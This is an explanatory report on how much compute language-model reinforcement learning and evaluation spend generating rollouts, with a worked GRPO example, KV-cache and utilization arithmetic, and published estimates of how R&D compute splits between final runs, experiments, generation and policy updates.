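# Rollout and evaluation inference in the cost of AI experiments

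## What a rollout is and what it takes to produce one

A rollout, sometimes called a trajectory, is one complete attempt by a language model at a task, which a program or a person then scores. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely. In an evaluation, researchers collect attempts to measure how good the model already is. Both require running the model for the full length of every attempt. This is called inference, and it uses processor time separately from the learning step that changes the model.

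### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion of them.

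Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which adjusts them until the model gives a high probability to the actual next token in a large, fixed body of text. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the reasoning model it built from DeepSeek-V3. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, but getting it to answer questions well takes more work. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token prediction on a much smaller set of good answers.

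Reinforcement learning requires a way to score what the model writes, but no good answers for it to copy. A program can check the final answer to a maths question with a known result, or run the code written for a coding task against tests. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model for its first version, R1-Zero, because its researchers suspected that human-written solutions would narrow what the model tried. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives probabilities for the next token.

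### One maths problem through the training loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey 80 methods for making rollouts cheaper. They describe a common loop, which individual projects rearrange in various ways:

1. A controller picks a batch of B tasks.
2. The policy generates G rollouts for each task, so B × G in all.
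3. A verifier (a program or model that checks whether a rollout succeeded) gives each rollout a score, the reward.
4. The training program turns the rewards into a change of the weights, the policy update.
5. The new weights go out to the processors that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

Picking tasks takes almost no time. Everything else does, and the fraction that goes into producing rollouts is the generation share.

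One problem in *DeepSeek-R1* is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The obvious method is to square both sides twice, which gives a fourth-degree equation with four real roots. Only one of them satisfies the original equation, so a solver who adds all four without checking them gets 0.

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at every question. The prompt is identical each time, but each token is drawn at random, so the attempts soon diverge. Some will check the roots, some won't, and one may run for thousands of tokens before reaching an answer. DeepSeek capped an attempt at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the cap. An answer-matching program then gives 1 to each attempt whose final answer agrees with the reference and 0 to the rest. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the answer in the required format. Where no program can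 check the result, some projects use a judge, a language model that scores a rollout by writing out an assessment.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. A raw score of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy problem nearly every attempt would get it. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, therefore grades on a curve. An attempt with reward r_i, in a group of G attempts at the same problem, gets the advantage

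$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 had succeeded, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, because the rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage in absolute value. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, as in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With 4 successes, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25.

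The policy update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the tokens in the others. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a wrong attempt contains ten lines of sound algebra and one slip at the end, the update lowers the probability of all of it. The method relies on such errors averaging out over many groups. To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, the method limits how much the update can gain by moving any probability away from its value at the time of generation, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek made 10,400 of these updates for R1-Zero, each on 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

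GRPO comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The established method, proximal policy optimization, compared each attempt with an estimate from a second network, which was usually about as large as the policy and had to be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and arithmetic but requires several rollouts of the same problem. The update also has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group, because the average can't be computed until every attempt has a score. Xu (2026), in a guide to the engineering of such training, lists this wait as one of three constraints that dominate wall-clock time.

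Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 attempts per question, *DeepSeek-R1* uses 16, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), which compares training methods for models that call software tools, uses 8. For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer problems per update. But smaller groups are more likely to be what Gholipour and colleagues call degenerate, meaning that every attempt gets the same reward. The advantages are then all zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group even though all its rollouts had to be generated. For a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, the chance of a degenerate group is about 43% with 8 attempts, 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64. The group size need not stay the same throughout training. The algorithm in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) adjusts it during training while keeping the total number of rollouts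 fixed.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Producing the 16 attempts and learning from them put very different loads on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of this work. Generation starts with prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. Then, in decode, it writes the output one token at a time, running the full model once for each token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 10,000 runs, which must happen in order because each token depends on the ones before it.

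To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every run, the model keeps a KV cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector from each attention layer for every token it has read or written. Attention is the operation through which a new token draws on earlier ones. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, compare the cache to a private notebook that grows by one entry per token and is reread in full by the model at every decode step.

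A GPU does arithmetic and fetches data from its memory at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a short guide from the Belgian chip-research centre imec, summarises this with one ratio, the number of arithmetic operations per byte fetched. The ratio is high in prefill, because all the text is already there and each weight, once fetched, is used for every token in it. It is also high in pretraining, and ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, attributes part of the success of the current type of language model to how efficiently pretraining uses parallel hardware. The ratio is high in a policy update too, since by then each rollout is finished text and the program can process all of its tokens together.

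Decoding does little arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. To write one token for one user, the GPU fetches the weights, uses each of them once, and then fetches them again for the next token. The arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, which lowers utilization (the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job uses).

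The standard remedy is batching. If the GPU decodes many attempts at once, each fetch of the weights serves all of them, and above a certain batch size the multiplications with the weights are again limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory speed. Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each attempt has its own. Reading the caches stays limited by memory speed at any batch size, and the amount to read grows with the length of the text.

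The caches also take up memory. *PackKV* (2025) reports that a CodeLlama model with 7 billion weights needs 50 gigabytes for its cache at 100,000 tokens of text, compared with 14 for its weights. Newer designs store far less per token. Ho and colleagues put the cache of one large Qwen model at 15 gigabytes for a million tokens, about a thirtieth as much per token, though even this is comparable to the size of all the weights the model uses at each step. Long attempts therefore make each token slower to write and leave room for fewer attempts in the batch, so batching helps less.

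### Why rollouts go out of date

Rollouts go out of date during training because the policy that generates them changes with every update, whereas pretraining text stays the same throughout a run. After a few hundred updates, an old attempt at the square-root problem may contain mistakes that the current model no longer makes and lack ones that it has started to make. Training the model to correct the old mistakes is mostly wasted effort.

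*DeepSeekMath* directly compares two ways of sampling training answers, using a model with 1.3 billion weights. One version trained on correct answers sampled once from the initial model, and the other trained on correct answers sampled from the current model throughout. The two did about equally well early on, as one would expect while the current model still resembled the initial one. Later, the version with fresh samples did clearly better.

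Off-policy learning is learning from rollouts that an older policy produced, and a rollout's staleness is the number of updates since that policy. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time for R1-Zero and split them into 16 batches, so the last of the 16 updates used rollouts that were 15 updates old. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) presents evidence that developers can use much staler rollouts than people had assumed, with comparable or better results, but they still have to keep generating new rollouts. Each time the weights change, any stored KV cache also becomes useless, because it holds the old model's intermediate results.

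Rollout generation runs on the same software that companies use to serve chatbots, but Gholipour and colleagues point out several differences between the two jobs. A chatbot service has to answer each user quickly, whereas in a training run where the update waits for the whole batch, the last rollout to finish determines how long the wait is. The trainer also has all the tasks in advance and can reorder them. Finally, the generation software has to pass on the probability it assigned to each token, because the update uses those probabilities. If the training software computes slightly different probabilities from the same weights, the update goes subtly wrong.

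### Episodes: attempts that use tools

A model can answer the square-root problem in one stretch of writing, but to fix a bug in a software project it may need to open files, run the tests, edit the code and run the tests again. A rollout in which the model acts over many turns with tools or an environment is called an episode. The model writes a command, receives the output, writes another command, and so on until it stops or hits a limit. The episode may be scored only once, at the end.

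Producing an episode involves everything that a single answer does, plus reading tool output and waiting for tools to run. The text returned by the tools joins the context, so at each turn the model has to prefill new material on top of a growing history. If the KV cache from the previous turn is still on the same GPU, only the new material needs processing. If the cache has gone, perhaps because other episodes needed the memory, the GPU has to process the whole history again or fetch the cache from elsewhere. Xu also lists this among the three constraints that dominate wall-clock time. While a tool such as a test suite runs, the model generates nothing, but its cache still occupies memory unless the system evicts it. Episodes also vary in length more than single answers do, which lengthens the wait for the slowest member of a group.

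### Evaluation: the loop without its update

An evaluation follows the first part of the same loop. Researchers pick tasks, the model generates rollouts, and a verifier or judge scores them. The researchers then average the scores instead of computing advantages, and they don't update the weights.

Repeated attempts are common here too, but here the reason is that a single random attempt gives a noisy measurement. DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, throughout training. Averaged over single attempts, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts at each question. Each such test during training is an evaluation that requires its own rollouts.

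Because the weights do not change during an evaluation, its rollouts never go stale, and researchers can store them and score them again later by another standard. A slow rollout also matters less than in training, because it does not delay a weight update. But an evaluator cannot drop the problems that the model always solves. A trainer may reasonably do so, since a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward provides no learning signal, but leaving those problems out of an evaluation would bias the score. Methods that lower the cost per token therefore help both training and evaluation, while many methods that reduce the number of rollouts help only training.

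Developers have worked hardest on the efficiency of pretraining, where the text is fixed and speed is limited mainly by arithmetic. Do those gains also lower the cost of rollouts, which developers must keep generating afresh and which depend heavily on memory? And as tasks grow from a page of algebra to hours of work with tools, does each experiment cost more even while the price per token falls?

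## How much AI research compute goes to reinforcement learning

Laboratories use compute for reinforcement learning both in the runs that produce released models and in the experiments that lead up to them. Outsiders have estimated how research budgets divide between final runs and everything else, and a few developers have compared the compute used for reinforcement learning and pretraining within a single model. There is much less public evidence about the experiments, even though most of the money goes to them.

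### Final training runs take a small part of the budget

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated OpenAI's 2024 budget from press reports on documents shown to investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on serving its models to customers, and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the $3 billion and the $2 billion to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

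Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the released models. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying all the low ends gives about $130 million and all the high ends about $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. The central estimate for all the released models was roughly $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute. This share does not depend heavily on the two-year assumption. It rises to about 12% if research compute cost only $1 billion, and falls to about 7% if OpenAI spread the cost over four years. The documents date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter, but they would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the total.

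Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for Epoch on two Chinese developers. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026: $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. Both firms publish most of their models, so Epoch can estimate the arithmetic that went into each one, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Denain and Wu turned that into money with

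$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The estimates match each firm's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a firm pays for training months before a release. They are based on 50,000 random draws of utilization and price from plausible ranges.

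The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute providers, so adding the hardware it owns would probably lower its share. The finding that final runs are a minority of spending seems solid, since it holds for firms whose budgets differ by a factor of 35. The ranking of the firms is much less certain. Denain and Wu wondered whether firms behind the frontier can skip experiments and put more of their budget into final runs. MiniMax fits that idea and Z.ai doesn't, and they draw no conclusion from three data points.

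The rest of the budget goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. It also pays for failed jobs, debugging and idle time between runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending.

Much AI research involves no reinforcement learning. For example, *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million to about 35 billion active weights (the weights a model uses for any one token). Microsoft's researchers try each proposed change to the design or the data at several sizes, because many improvements shrink as models grow. They judge the results mainly by how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen, which requires no rollouts.

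Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half R&D and half inference, where "inference" means serving customers. Rollout generation is technically inference too, but it falls in the R&D half because Epoch counts post-training as part of the final run.

### Most of the uncertainty is in the experiments

Let s be the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs, f the share of final-run compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and e the same share for everything else. Reinforcement learning then takes

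$$R = s f + (1 - s)\,e$$

of the R&D budget. With s at 10%, moving f all the way from 1% to 85% adds only 8.4 percentage points to R. Moving e from 10% to 50% adds 36. Developers' public statements are nearly all about f.

The evidence on e is indirect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Epoch AI argues that scaling up reinforcement learning takes a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive with larger models because the model has to run inside the training environments. If that is right, e has been rising. But R&D spending would also have grown if OpenAI had run more pretraining experiments, so we can't tell from the totals whether e rose.

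### Reinforcement learning against pretraining in a single model

The figures for f usually refer to post-training, which is all training after pretraining and includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. According to the same Epoch article, most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. While post-training was 1% of the total, tripling it increased total training compute by only about 2%.

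Epoch illustrates the effect with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training gets similar performance from a model that cost $20 million to pretrain. Post-training rises from 1% to 9% of the total cost in this example, which shows that its share can grow without any increase in spending on it. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

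Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, each further tripling would take about as much compute as tripling the whole training budget, and in September 2025 Epoch didn't expect the pace to last much more than a year. Epoch infers, without confirmation from OpenAI, that OpenAI made GPT-5 by scaling post-training on a smaller model as far as time and experiment compute allowed. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, from o1-preview to the December 2024 preview of o3, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

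Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published much higher figures. It says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than for Composer 1, using the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning for Composer 1 used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining.

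Cursor built the next version, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a model built on the same Kimi checkpoint. On the product page, Cursor says 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL". If both figures measure the base model in the same way, Cursor's own compute nearly doubled in about two months, from 3 to 5.7 times the base model's.

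The 75% and 85% are upper limits for reinforcement learning, and the true figures could be well below them, because both percentages also include continued pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as the first of two training phases, in which the model does more next-token prediction, mostly on code. Composer 2.5 went through continued pretraining too. Cursor has a reason to use a lot of compute on this phase. Its researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by an identical reinforcement learning run, and found that the versions with lower prediction error after continued pretraining earned higher rewards.

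There are other reasons not to treat Cursor's shares as typical. Cursor didn't pretrain Kimi K2.5, so its figure for the base model's compute must come from Moonshot or from an estimate. Robinson gave his figure after users had found traces of Kimi in a product whose launch announcement hadn't mentioned it, when Cursor had an obvious interest in emphasizing its own contribution. More importantly, a firm that starts from a free base model can spend nearly all of its training budget on later training. A laboratory that pretrains its own models has to pay for both stages, and it can reuse one pretrained model for several products, so the share depends on how it divides the pretraining bill among them.

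Microsoft is closer to the ordinary case, since it pretrained its base model from scratch on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Microsoft AI reports 51 hours of overhead and an ideal duration equal to 90% of the actual one, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or 4.2 million GPU-hours. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of the newer GB300s, 4,096 of them for generating rollouts. A job of that size would need to run for about 36 days to match pretraining's GPU-hours. Microsoft trained three specialist models by reinforcement learning (for science and maths, for coding agents, and for helpfulness and safety), then merged them and did a short final run. It is quite plausible that reinforcement learning used as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but GPU counts without running times don't establish this.

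| Published | Model or firm | Figure | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, on 2024 models | OpenAI's o-series | 1–30% of the base model's compute | Assumed range for the training added to the base model, in FLOP | Epoch AI |
| September 2025 | Most language models until about 2024 | Post-training about 1% of pretraining | Outside estimate; all post-training, final runs only | Epoch AI |
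| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Less compute than GPT-4.5 | Outside estimate; whole final run, without experiments | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Post-training above 100% of pretraining | Developer's statement; all post-training, against the base model's pretraining | Cursor |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai | 9.6%, 22.6%, 12.3% of R&D compute | Outside estimates in dollars; final runs, with pretraining and post-training together | Denain and Wu |
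| March 2026 | Composer 2 | About 75% of the model's compute | Executive's statement; continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | eWeek |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | 85% of the model's compute | Developer's statement; "additional training and RL" | Cursor |
| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | 4,864 GPUs, against about 8,000 for pretraining | GPUs in the largest reinforcement learning job, not GPU-hours | Microsoft AI |

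Reinforcement learning has fairly clearly grown from a negligible share of the final training run's compute to a large one, and for at least one developer, post-training uses more compute than the original pretraining. How far this holds for laboratories that pretrain their own large models is much less certain.

### The same run can give very different shares

Reinforcement learning's share of compute depends heavily on whether compute is measured in operations or GPU time. Decoding has low utilization, so an operation takes more GPU time during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they use 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix.

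If a model's pretraining and reinforcement learning use equal FLOP, the geometric midpoint of the main-text range implies that reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as pretraining and makes up 70% of the total cost. The midpoint of the appendix range implies about 7 times as much, or 88% of the total. Reinforcement learning's share of the same run could therefore be reported as 50% by FLOP or 88% by cost, and Cursor's term "compute" could mean either measure. Both measures also leave out the CPUs that run code environments, which Composer 2's training used in four regions of the world.

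It can also be hard to say which runs count as part of the final training run. When a Microsoft reinforcement learning run collapsed, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on about a million rollouts saved from that run and continued from there. The collapsed run contributed to the released model, but one could as easily count it as an experiment. Epoch raises a similar question about large models used to generate training data for smaller ones.

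No closed frontier developer publishes how its compute divides between rollouts, policy updates and evaluations. Budgeting requires that split because different methods reduce the cost of each. Microsoft's ratio of roughly five rollout GPUs to one learning GPU describes one job, and GPU allocation is only a rough guide to how time divides within a training step. Evaluations can also be expensive, and their compute is even harder to separate out. Cursor tests its model during training by moving GPUs to a separate deployment for each version it checks, and a total for the training run might or might not include these tests.

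Cursor's next model may provide a better comparison. The company is using ten times more total compute to train it from scratch with SpaceXAI, so this time its own costs will include pretraining.

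## Measuring the split between generating rollouts and updating the model

Academic groups and makers of open training software publish this split, while frontier developers keep theirs private. The published figures for generation's share range from 49% to over 90%, partly because models and tasks differ and partly because people count differently. Anyone budgeting a run therefore does better to measure the split in a short trial than to borrow a figure. Measuring it takes an itemized record of one training step and some care with units.

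### The ledger of one training step

Leaving aside the choice of tasks, Gholipour and colleagues divide a step into four phases: rollout, scoring, policy update, and weight transfer, in which the new weights go out to the GPUs that generate. If the phases run one after another, a training run of K steps takes

$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(T_{\text{roll}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{score}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{update}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{transfer}}^{(t)}\right)$$

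K is the number of training steps the policy needs to reach the quality the researcher wants, and it depends on how the researcher generates and uses the rollouts. A change that shortens every step by a third but requires 50% more steps leaves the total training time unchanged.

| Phase | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rollout | Time from the first request to the last finished attempt; tokens read and written; rollouts thrown away |
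| Scoring | Time the update spends waiting for scores; any GPUs that run a judge |
| Policy update | Time; number of passes over the rollouts; passes through any second network |
| Weight transfer | Time for which generation or training has to pause |

Time becomes GPU-hours when each phase's duration is multiplied by the number of GPUs the job holds during it, busy or not:

$$H = \frac{1}{3600}\sum_{p} n_p\,T_p$$

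If the same GPUs run every phase in turn, each phase's share of the time equals its share of GPU-hours. Many large jobs use separate groups of GPUs for generation and training, so the two shares differ.

Real training steps include a few other operations. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open-source training system whose basic loop also saves a copy of the model when one is due, clears the trainer's data from GPU memory if generation and training share GPUs, and runs any scheduled evaluation. Saves and evaluations happen only on some steps, so a researcher who times three ordinary steps may miss them. The cost of evaluation also depends on whether generation and training take turns. If they do, an evaluation can use the rollout GPUs while they wait for the update, which adds almost nothing to the cost of the run. In an asynchronous run, the rollout GPUs generate continuously, so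 the same evaluation takes GPU time that would otherwise produce training data.

### Counting the arithmetic

Counting operations gives an estimate of the split before running anything. When a model reads or writes a token, each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2N operations for N active weights. Training on that token starts with the same 2N. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, then takes about 4N, because at every layer it computes both the error to pass to the previous layer and the change to the layer's own weights. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token. These counts leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, so they are too low for very long rollouts.

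If the update uses each generated token once, generation takes 2N operations out of 8N, or a quarter. Turning operations into GPU time means dividing by utilization. Suppose generation runs at 5% of the chip's peak speed and training at 30%. Generation then takes 2N/0.05 = 40N units of GPU time and training takes 6N/0.30 = 20N, so generation uses two thirds of the GPU-hours with a quarter of the arithmetic. In general, with utilization u_g for generation, u_t for training, and E passes over the rollouts, the generation share is

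$$g = \frac{1}{1 + 3E\,\dfrac{u_g}{u_t}}$$

Repeated passes lower the share quickly, because they add training work without adding any rollouts. With training at 30%:

| Utilization in generation | 1 pass | 2 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

Training can make several updates per batch of rollouts while passing over each rollout only once. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek made 16 updates per batch, each on a different sixteenth of the rollouts. Extra forward passes do change the split. Penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model requires running that copy on every rollout, which adds 2N per token and lowers the generation share in the example from 67% to 60%.

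How realistic are 5% and 30%? Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining, and a policy update is similar work, so 30% is reasonable if slightly optimistic. Their 5–20% for reinforcement learning isn't comparable with the 5% here, because it covers the whole of reinforcement learning, updates included. The example's overall utilization is 8N operations over 60N units of time, about 13%, which is inside that range. One can also work backwards. If U is the overall utilization and each token gets one training pass, the generation share is

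$$g = 1 - \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{U}{u_t}$$

With u_t at 30%, the 5–20% range in their main text gives a generation share of 50–88%, and the 1–10% range in their appendix gives 75–98%. They chose these ranges to estimate dollar costs and did not measure them on a training run, so the ranges are weak evidence about the generation share of any particular run.

The same arithmetic gives a rough cost for a model with 32 billion active weights and a step of 512 rollouts, each 8,000 tokens long. On a chip with the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800, 989 trillion operations per second, generation takes about 1.5 GPU-hours and the update about 0.7. At their prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the step costs $3.30 to $6.60, and a thousand steps cost $3,300 to $6,600. Scoring, weight transfer and waiting add to these costs.

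### Published generation shares

| Generation share of time | Model | Outputs | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Qwen3-32B | Lengths copied from real service traffic | 16 Ascend 910B | Gholipour and colleagues |
| 58% | Qwen3-32B | Same prompts, longer outputs | 16 Ascend 910B | Gholipour and colleagues |
| At least 50% | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step-by-step reasoning | 4 Nvidia A40 | Jiang and colleagues |
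| 65% on average | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Maths problems, four training methods | Not given with the figure | Chang and colleagues |
| Up to 70% | Not given with the figure | Up to 16,000 tokens | Not given with the figure | Zhang and colleagues, *SortedRL* |
| About 70%, 85% and over 90% | Various | Over 90% only for long outputs | Various | Earlier papers cited by Gholipour and colleagues |

All of these describe synchronous training, or training close to it, where the update waits for the rollouts.

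The measurements by Gholipour and colleagues are the best documented. They took a week of logs from an Azure service that handles requests with text and images, and replayed each request as a training prompt with matching input and output lengths. They used these prompts to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO on 16 Ascend 910B processors, Huawei's alternative to GPUs. Rollouts took 49% of the average step over the first 60 steps. When they kept the prompts but lengthened the outputs to imitate long reasoning, the share rose to 58%.

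If every phase had grown in proportion to the output, the share would have stayed at 49%. Generation time must have grown about 1.4 times as much as the time for everything else. This is probably partly because weight transfer takes the same time however long the rollouts are. Longer outputs also need larger KV caches, which slow the generation of each token, and they tend to leave more processors idle while the longest attempt finishes.

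In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) trained a much smaller model on four A40 GPUs and found that rollouts took at least half of the training time at every batch size they tried. Generation time grew in proportion to the number of rollouts only above a certain batch size, so a trial with a small batch can overstate how long each rollout will take in the real run.

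*SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for explaining the spread because it gives the seconds behind the percentages. It reports timings for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained in four ways. Generation took 31.5 of 47.5 seconds (66%) under proximal policy optimization, 31.8 of 42.9 (74%) under GRPO, 44.1 of 81.7 (54%) under DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, and 49.0 of 74.8 (66%) under ReTool, in which the model uses tools over several turns. The four percentages average 65%, the figure in the table.

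The DAPO run generated the most text but spent the smallest share of its time generating. Dividing the reported generation time by the reported time per token implies about 1.3 million tokens per step for DAPO and 380,000 for GRPO. Generation took 33 microseconds per token under DAPO and 84 under GRPO, probably because DAPO kept more attempts in the batch at once, so each fetch of the weights was used for more tokens. The rest of the step took 28 or 29 microseconds per token in both. The proximal policy optimization run spent 53 microseconds per token outside generation, nearly twice as much, which fits with training a second network.

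So spending more on tokens doesn't by itself mean a higher generation share. Longer attempts tend to raise the share and fuller batches tend to lower it. It also depends on the number of networks and passes in the update. Figures above 85% are therefore believable for long reasoning, where several of these factors raise the share, but they are a poor default for other work.

### Time, GPU-hours, operations and money

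Five different generation shares can all be correct for the same run. For example, a job might hold 16 GPUs for rollouts, rented at $1.50 an hour each, and 8 for training, rented at $3 an hour each. Generation takes 60 seconds and the update takes 40, the two phases alternate, and each token gets one training pass.

| Measure | Rollouts | Update | Generation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2N per token | 6N per token | 25% |
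| Step time | 60 s | 40 s | 60% |
| GPU time at work | 960 GPU-seconds | 320 GPU-seconds | 75% |
| GPU time paid for | 1,600 GPU-seconds | 800 GPU-seconds | 67% |
| Money | $0.67 | $0.67 | 50% |

The rental bill depends on the last two rows, because an idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy one. Estimating how much sooner a run would finish requires the share of step time. The share of operations is useful mainly for comparing runs on different hardware, or for comparing with pretraining, whose size developers usually give in operations. Total spending can also include expenses that no GPU measure covers, such as rented machines for running code or fees for an outside judge.

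Gholipour and colleagues also caution that a method can reduce the number of tokens, the other common measure, and still take longer, for instance because each GPU decodes fewer attempts at once.

### How developers divide their processors

When an asynchronous job generates rollouts and trains on separate groups of GPUs, generation never stops, so its share of step time isn't meaningful. The nearest substitute is the ratio of rollout GPUs to training GPUs. Neither group has to wait if this ratio matches the ratio of generation work to training work, which is u_t / (3E × u_g) by the earlier formula. With the example's 5% and 30%, that comes to two rollout GPUs per training GPU.

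Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used the same two-to-one ratio for a model with 16 billion weights, 2.8 billion of them active. Of their 24 AMD GPUs, 16 generated rollouts and 8 trained the model. Each step needed 512 rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens. The match with the example may be a coincidence. Their generation software ran in units of eight GPUs, so with eight GPUs training, the ratio had to be a whole number to one. They also kept the same split in a later stage where generation and training took turns, and no ratio can keep both sides busy in that arrangement.

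RadixArk trained GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights and 40 billion active ones, on command-line tasks using 64 GPUs, with 32 generating rollouts and 32 updating the model. Memory determined the layout on the training side. Each GPU's share of the optimizer's running statistics came to about 279 gigabytes, more than the GPU can hold, so the software had to stream them to disk. The even split reflects how many GPUs the model needs to fit, so it doesn't show how long each job takes.

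The median step in RadixArk's run took 263 seconds on 64 GPUs, or 4.7 GPU-hours for a batch of 64 rollouts. That is about four and a half GPU-minutes per rollout, including training. Up to 128 episodes were under way at any time, but only 90 to 100 were generating. The others were mostly waiting for tools.

Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job had more than five rollout GPUs for every training GPU. If both groups of GPUs stayed busy, training ran at 30% utilization, and the model trained on each rollout once, generation would have run at about 2% utilization. That is plausible for long outputs, but Microsoft could also have spread the rollouts over more GPUs to finish them sooner.

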